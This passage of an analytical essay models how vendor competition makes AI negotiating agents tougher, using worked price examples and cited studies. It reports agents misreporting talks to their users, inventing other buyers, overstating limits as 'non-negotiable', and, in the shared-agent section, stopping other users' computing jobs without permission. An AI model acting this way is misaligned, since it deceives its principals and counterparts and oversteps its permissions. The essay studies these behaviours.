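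The models also predict that an agent's success depends on which other agents are common. The MIT competition recorded how each agent did against every other, so its data could partly test this. One could group the agents by the offers they refused, calculate what each group earned against each of the others, and apply the replicator dynamic to those earnings. This would show which of the existing agents would become dominant, and whether clients would be better or worse off afterward. Vaccaro and colleagues committed to releasing all the transcripts, instructions and outcomes once a journal accepted their paper.

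The competition does not show what new agents vendors would build in response to the results, because the designers revised their agents only once, after a single round of feedback, and could not revise them again after the final. The cycle of fair, accommodating and greedy agents in Dawid and Dermietzel's simulations takes much longer than that. To see whether AI agents go through such a cycle, researchers would have to repeat the competition many times, letting clients switch agents and vendors release new ones after each round.

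## How clients compare agents and how many vendors compete

Whether clients switch to tougher agents depends on which results they compare. The table shows three measures for a lone tough seller in the price example.

| Seller's toughness | Negotiations that close | Average gain per closed deal | Average gain per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 25 | 25 |
| 33.3 | 67% | 50 | 33.3 |
| 60 | 40% | 70 | 28 |
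| 90 | 10% | 92.5 | 9.25 |

Clients who compare how often agents close deals will choose the straightforward one. Those who compare the average gain per negotiation, counting failures as zero, will choose the agent with a toughness of 33.3. Those who compare the average gain from closed deals alone will always choose the tougher of two agents, even one that loses nine deals out of ten.

If clients on both sides look only at closed deals, toughness keeps rising. When both sides have a toughness of 25, each gains 37.5 per closed deal and 18.75 per negotiation. At 40, the gain per closed deal rises to 45, but four out of five negotiations fail, so the gain per negotiation falls to 9. A vendor could therefore advertise a higher gain per closed deal with every release while its clients gained less per negotiation.

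The way clients pay also affects how tough a vendor wants its agent to be. A vendor that takes 10% of a lone seller's gains earns the most with a toughness of 33.3. If the seller also pays a fee of 2 for each completed deal, the vendor's best toughness falls to 20, and a fee of 5 lowers it to zero. A much higher fee could tempt the vendor to accept deals that leave the client worse off.

### What clients can see

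Unlike a completed deal, which leaves an invoice, a failed negotiation may leave no record. Even if a purchasing department logs every attempt, it may still not know which failed negotiations could have ended in a deal. A supplier that turned down $8,600 might have accepted $8,700, or it might have needed $9,500.

Liang and Xu could distinguish the value that agents created from the value they gave to the other side or destroyed, because they had set both sides' payoffs and knew what fully rational bargainers would have done. A client can't make this distinction because it knows only its own payoffs.

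Clients may also have to rely on the agent's own account of the talks. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models. In some of the negotiations, a simulated user could talk to the agent, and agents misreported the talks to the user in about 13% of these. One agent urged its user to accept a price, claiming that the seller would not go lower, though the seller had never said so. The rate of misreporting ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

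Having a user also made the agents sound firmer. They presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17% of negotiations when they had a user and 3% when they did not. One user described a price as a strong target but not a minimum, but the agent told the other side it was "non-negotiable". Such claims barely correlated with payoffs (0.08), so clients who compare payoffs would give vendors little reason to encourage or prevent them.

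Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average than agents without one, but the gain disappeared when the user sent only stock replies. In a negotiation over a service contract, having a user raised Claude Haiku 4.5's payoff by 38% but lowered Claude Sonnet 5's by 23%. Each model bargained against a copy of itself, so these figures don't show which model negotiates better. But a ranking based on agents working alone could mislead clients who stay involved.

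### Small samples

In the MIT competition, it took about 200 negotiations per agent to identify the leaders. Most clients will see far fewer, and small samples affect comparisons in other ways besides adding noise.

Suppose a seller in the price example tries a straightforward agent and a tough one once each, and keeps the one that earned more. The seller will keep the tough agent in 61% of cases if its toughness is 33.3, but in only 40% if its toughness is 60, even though an agent that tough earns more on average than the straightforward one. The very tough agent makes all its money in a minority of negotiations, so it usually earns nothing in a single trial. The agent most likely to win such a trial has a toughness of 25.

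If each agent handled ten negotiations, the one with a toughness of 33.3 would win about 82% of the time. Few clients will run even this test, and Anthropic's survey after Project Deal suggests that many won't notice when another agent would have done better.

Clients may instead leave a vendor after a bad experience. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) proposes simulating users who gradually shift their demand, try alternatives after poor outcomes or abandon a service they once favored. If every failed negotiation drove a client away, an agent with a toughness of 33.3 would lose a third of its clients after one negotiation each. A straightforward agent would lose none, so it would spread despite earning less.

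### How people choose AI help

People don't always choose the form of help that gets the best results. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade colored chips in groups of three. Each person played one game with an advisor that recommended moves, one with a coach that commented on the player's own plan, and one with a delegate that could act without approval. All three assistants used the same model, and players could ignore the AI on any turn.

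For future games, 44% of participants preferred the advisor, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted no AI. Many who chose the advisor liked keeping control. Yet only the delegate seemed to improve results. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI had achieved 54% of the possible gains. Access to the delegate added about 8 percentage points, compared with less than 1 for the advisor and 3 for the coach. Even the delegate's effect was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

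The advisor's proposals were good, but players often changed or ignored them. If many clients want the power to overrule their agents, the toughness that vendors build in will have less effect.

The experiment concerned kinds of help from a single source, so it doesn't show how people choose between vendors. The instructions also avoided mentioning that the AI was better at the game than most people, so clients who could see published scores might choose differently.

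Older experiments suggest that clients sometimes want an agent less generous than they would be themselves. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), people repeatedly either decided how much money to share with someone or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got much less when agents decided, often almost nothing. The researchers suggest that people may delegate to avoid direct responsibility for selfish behavior. In *Robbing Peter to pay Paul?*, hired agents could take money from a charity for their employers. Employers had a financial incentive to hire selfish agents, although prosocial agents created the largest total gain.

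### When a vendor's agents meet each other

Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that evolutionary models usually treat artificial agents as independent, although one company may own many of them. Shared ownership matters for toughness because a vendor gains nothing overall when one of its clients takes money from another.

Suppose each vendor in the price example has a share q of the clients on both sides and gives all its agents the same toughness. An agent then meets another agent from the same vendor with probability q. If a vendor chooses a toughness of x and all the others choose t, its agents earn on average

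25 − x²/100 when they meet each other

(100 − x − t)(100 + 3x − t)/400 when they meet other vendors' agents

A slight increase in x changes the first amount at the rate −x/50 and the second at the rate (100 − 3x − t)/200. At the vendor's best toughness, the loss from the first, weighted by q, equals the gain from the second, weighted by 1 − q. If every vendor chooses the same toughness, x equals t and

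q × t/50 = (1 − q) × (100 − 4t)/200, so t = 25(1 − q)

| Number of equal vendors | Toughness | Negotiations that end in impasse | Each side earns on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very many | 25 | 50% | 18.75 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 45% | 19.9 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 37.5% | 21.5 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 25% | 23.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 25 |

Having fewer vendors therefore reduces impasses only if the same vendors serve both sides. If one company supplied every buyer's agent and another supplied every seller's, no agent would negotiate with another from its own vendor. Toughness would be 25 and half of all negotiations would fail, as with many small vendors. A system that negotiates with human suppliers for a large retailer is in a similar position, since it doesn't face agents from its own vendor either.

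The advantage of a large vendor may also be short-lived. Suppose one vendor has 80% of the clients on both sides and another has 20%. The large vendor's best toughness is 4, because its agents mostly meet each other, and the small vendor's is 24. The large vendor's clients then average 23 and the small vendor's average 28, largely because the small vendor's agents mostly meet the large vendor's less tough agents. Clients who compare the two will move to the small vendor.

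### When clients reward the better vendor

The calculation so far assumes each vendor tries to maximize its own clients' average gain. But a client choosing between two vendors cares which one has the higher average, so a vendor can also win clients by lowering its competitor's results.

Suppose two vendors each have half of the clients on both sides and choose toughness x and y. Subtracting the second vendor's average from the first's gives

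lead = (x/2 − x²/100) − (y/2 − y²/100)

The first vendor controls only the part containing x, which is highest at x = 25. The same is true of the second vendor and y. Each vendor therefore does best by choosing 25 whatever the other does, and half of all negotiations again fail.

If both start at 12.5, for example, their clients average 23.4. A vendor that moves to 25 lowers its own clients' average to 22.1 but takes the lead, because its competitor's average falls to 20.5. Once the other vendor follows, both averages fall to 18.75 and neither leads. Several equal vendors that each try to beat the average of the others also end up at 25.

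A contest between two vendors for the lead is zero-sum, because one vendor's lead is the other's deficit. *Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) notes that symmetric two-player zero-sum games are exactly the games that result when two players in a symmetric game care only about their relative payoffs. Two vendors that care only about the lead therefore have no common interest in avoiding impasses.

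Vendors that copy whoever is ahead can reach the same outcome without meaning to hurt anyone. *Evolutionary Stability in Fiscal Competition* (2016) studies governments that imitate each other's tax policies. A policy is stable if a government that abandons it does worse than those that keep it. When there are only a few players, one can do better than the others in this comparison by harming them more than itself.

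#### Refusing offers that would help

Konrad and Morath found this effect in small populations that bargain through take-it-or-leave-it offers. Suppose a competitor's agent offers a vendor's agent 20% of the surplus. Accepting brings the vendor's client 20% but gives the competitor 80%. If there are only two vendors and each wants to be ahead, refusing is better because accepting would put the vendor behind. With ten vendors, accepting is better because the competitor's 80% raises the average of the other nine by only about 9% of the surplus. In general, a vendor among n equal vendors would refuse any share below 1/n.

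In Konrad and Morath's model, proposers may offer more than they would to a purely self-interested responder, but a trade can still fail even when the responder has no private information. To an observer, a responder's refusal looks the same as favoring one's own group or wanting to punish selfish proposers. A supplier might think an agent that refuses a small gain is defending fairness, when its vendor only wanted to stay ahead. In related work on war, Konrad and Morath (2015) found that selection in small groups of countries leads them to reject a wider range of peaceful settlements and fight instead.

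Such refusals can also protect an equal split. In Ellingsen's setting, suppose one of two equal vendors has greedy agents that demand 0.8 of the surplus. If the other vendor's agents are accommodating, its clients average 0.35 and the greedy vendor's clients average 0.4. If its agents are fair and refuse, its clients average only 0.25, but the greedy vendor's clients get nothing. A vendor that wanted to maximize its clients' gains would choose accommodating agents, while one that wanted its clients to do better than its rival's would choose fair ones. Competition for the lead increases impasses in the price example, but it can prevent greedy agents from spreading when the surplus is known.

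### Agents that recognize their own kind

A vendor whose agents recognize each other can make them tough only against competitors' agents. The table compares the outcomes for two equal vendors.

| | Same toughness toward everyone | No toughness toward own kind |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors maximize their own average | Toughness 12.5; 25% impasses; each side earns 23.4 | Toughness 25 toward the other vendor; 25% impasses; each side earns 21.9 |
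| Vendors maximize their lead | Toughness 25; 50% impasses; each side earns 18.75 | Toughness 50 toward the other vendor; 50% impasses; each side earns 12.5 |

Recognition leaves the number of impasses unchanged but increases the value lost to them. When every agent has a toughness of 12.5, negotiations fail only if the buyer's value is below 25. When toughness is 25 between the two networks and zero within each, negotiations between networks fail for any value below 50, so some of the lost deals are worth much more.

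In the worst case, agents from different vendors never reach a deal. A straightforward agent facing a competitor with a toughness of 50 would earn 6.25 on average, but the competitor would earn 31.25. A vendor that cared only about its lead over the competitor would rather have both earn nothing.

Recognition also changes which vendor clients prefer. Suppose one vendor has 80% of the clients, the other has 20%, and each maximizes its own clients' average. The large vendor's clients now average 23.75 and the small vendor's 20, because the large vendor's clients meet friendly counterparts more often. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) compare agents that work better with their own type to networked goods, which become more valuable as more people use them. Clients would keep moving to the larger vendor until it had the whole market and impasses disappeared.

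In the price example, replacing many small vendors with one raises each side's average by 6.25 per negotiation, but clients would not necessarily be better off, because a vendor without competitors could take much of that gain in fees. Hadfield and Koh also warn of "backdoor collusion", in which one company sells agents to competing firms that then keep prices high.

### Separate agents and a shared agent

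A single agent that knew both sides' limits could find every deal that benefits both. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving several users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The users' requests competed for resources such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a group food order, but the agents didn't haggle over prices.

In the computing task, a shared Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could send each other messages and 7% when they couldn't. In the group orders and bookings, the shared agent honored one user's special request about twice as often as the separate agents did. Each team used copies of the same model, so a common developer was not enough to make the agents coordinate. In the calculation, the vendor with share q avoids impasses because it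 deliberately sets its agents' toughness with all its clients in mind.

Much of the loss had little to do with toughness. In the computing task, only 10% of Claude Sonnet 5 agents in teams of 16 did anything. In the group orders, agents often checked out before reading another agent's message. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% honored the request, compared with 46% when they reran them without the block.

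GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without permission four to seven times per run on average, while Opus 5 agents never did. But runs with such interference usually completed more valuable work in total. In the clinic, better instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the shared agent's 84.3%.

*Worse Together* shows that separate agents can waste a lot of value even when nobody is trying to be stubborn, but it provides little evidence about how much more they would waste if they were stubborn. A shared agent would also be harder to introduce in a price negotiation, because buyer and seller would both have to trust it with their true limits.

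### Can vendors avoid the trap by design?

Unlike genes, vendors can anticipate what their competitors will do. A vendor that understands the price example knows that everyone loses if all agents become tough, so one might expect it to build a better agent.

Vendors can't escape the problem just by understanding it. Hadfield and Koh describe a game in which people first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain. They warn that this freedom to choose could lead to a "race to the bottom" that destroys surplus. In the price example with many small vendors, a toughness of 25 is each vendor's best choice when the others choose the same. Deliberate design would lead to the same result as blind selection, and probably faster.

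Foresight helps more when there are few vendors and each cares about its clients' average gain. Suppose two equal vendors offer straightforward agents, and their clients gain 25 on average. One vendor could raise its average to 26.8 by setting its agents' toughness to 14.3. If the other responded with its next release and both settled at 12.5, their averages would fall to 23.4. Compared with the original 25, the first vendor's average would be 1.8 higher for one release and 1.6 lower in every later one. A vendor that planned more than two releases ahead would have good reason to keep its agents straightforward.

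This reasoning fails if vendors care only about the lead. The lead is zero when both vendors have straightforward agents and also when both have a toughness of 25, so retaliation doesn't leave a vendor worse off than before. Clients bear the whole loss, and vendors would share it only if results became so poor that clients stopped using agents.

People who design incentives for others also seem to lean toward competition. In *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, Potters and Yang (2019) let people set the incentives of agents who then played a game for them. In theory, competitive incentives are best when the other side responds to an aggressive move by backing off, and cooperative ones are best when it responds in kind. Participants chose competitive incentives in the first case but did not choose cooperative ones in the second. Designers in the MIT competition likewise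 made their agents less warm, even though warmth had helped.

A vendor can still change the outcome by deliberately designing agents that selection would be unlikely to produce by small steps, such as agents that recognize their own kind. But the vendor has reason to make such agents friendly only within its own network.

### Reputation and rules of conduct

Vendors also care about their reputations, and many have rules about how their models may behave. But concern for reputation mostly protects the people who choose the vendor. In the laboratory experiments in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), advisers gave little self-serving advice when clients could use advisers' reputations to choose among them. A supplier negotiating with a buyer's agent doesn't have this influence, because the buyer chooses the vendor. The supplier can refuse to deal with that vendor's agents only if it can sell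 to someone else.

A reputation for loyalty to clients might even encourage toughness. An agent that never gives in may impress a purchasing manager more than one that settles quickly, especially if the manager can't tell which failed negotiations were impasses.

Rules against dishonesty are easier to keep under competition than rules against toughness. Pan and colleagues found that agents representing a user misled or improperly pressured the other side in 5.5% of negotiations, for example by misstating earlier offers or inventing other buyers. The rate was 0.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 12.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5. This behavior was essentially uncorrelated with payoffs, so a vendor could probably eliminate it without losing clients.

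But an honest agent can still be stubborn. If a vendor's agents truthfully say they won't pay more than $8,600, the supplier has more reason to believe them and lower its price. A rule against lying could therefore make stubbornness more profitable.

If just one vendor limited its agents' toughness, its clients would be at a disadvantage against tough counterparts. A limit that applied to every agent would avoid this problem. If no agent in the price example could exceed a toughness of 10, only 20% of negotiations would fail and each side would average 24.

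Anthropic wrote in its report on Project Deal that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf did not yet exist. A regulator or marketplace that wanted to limit toughness would also need to know the worst deal each client would accept, since it can't tell from an agent's refusal whether the client had a better offer. It could test agents in simulated negotiations where it set those limits itself, but clients could still make their agents tougher by giving them false limits.
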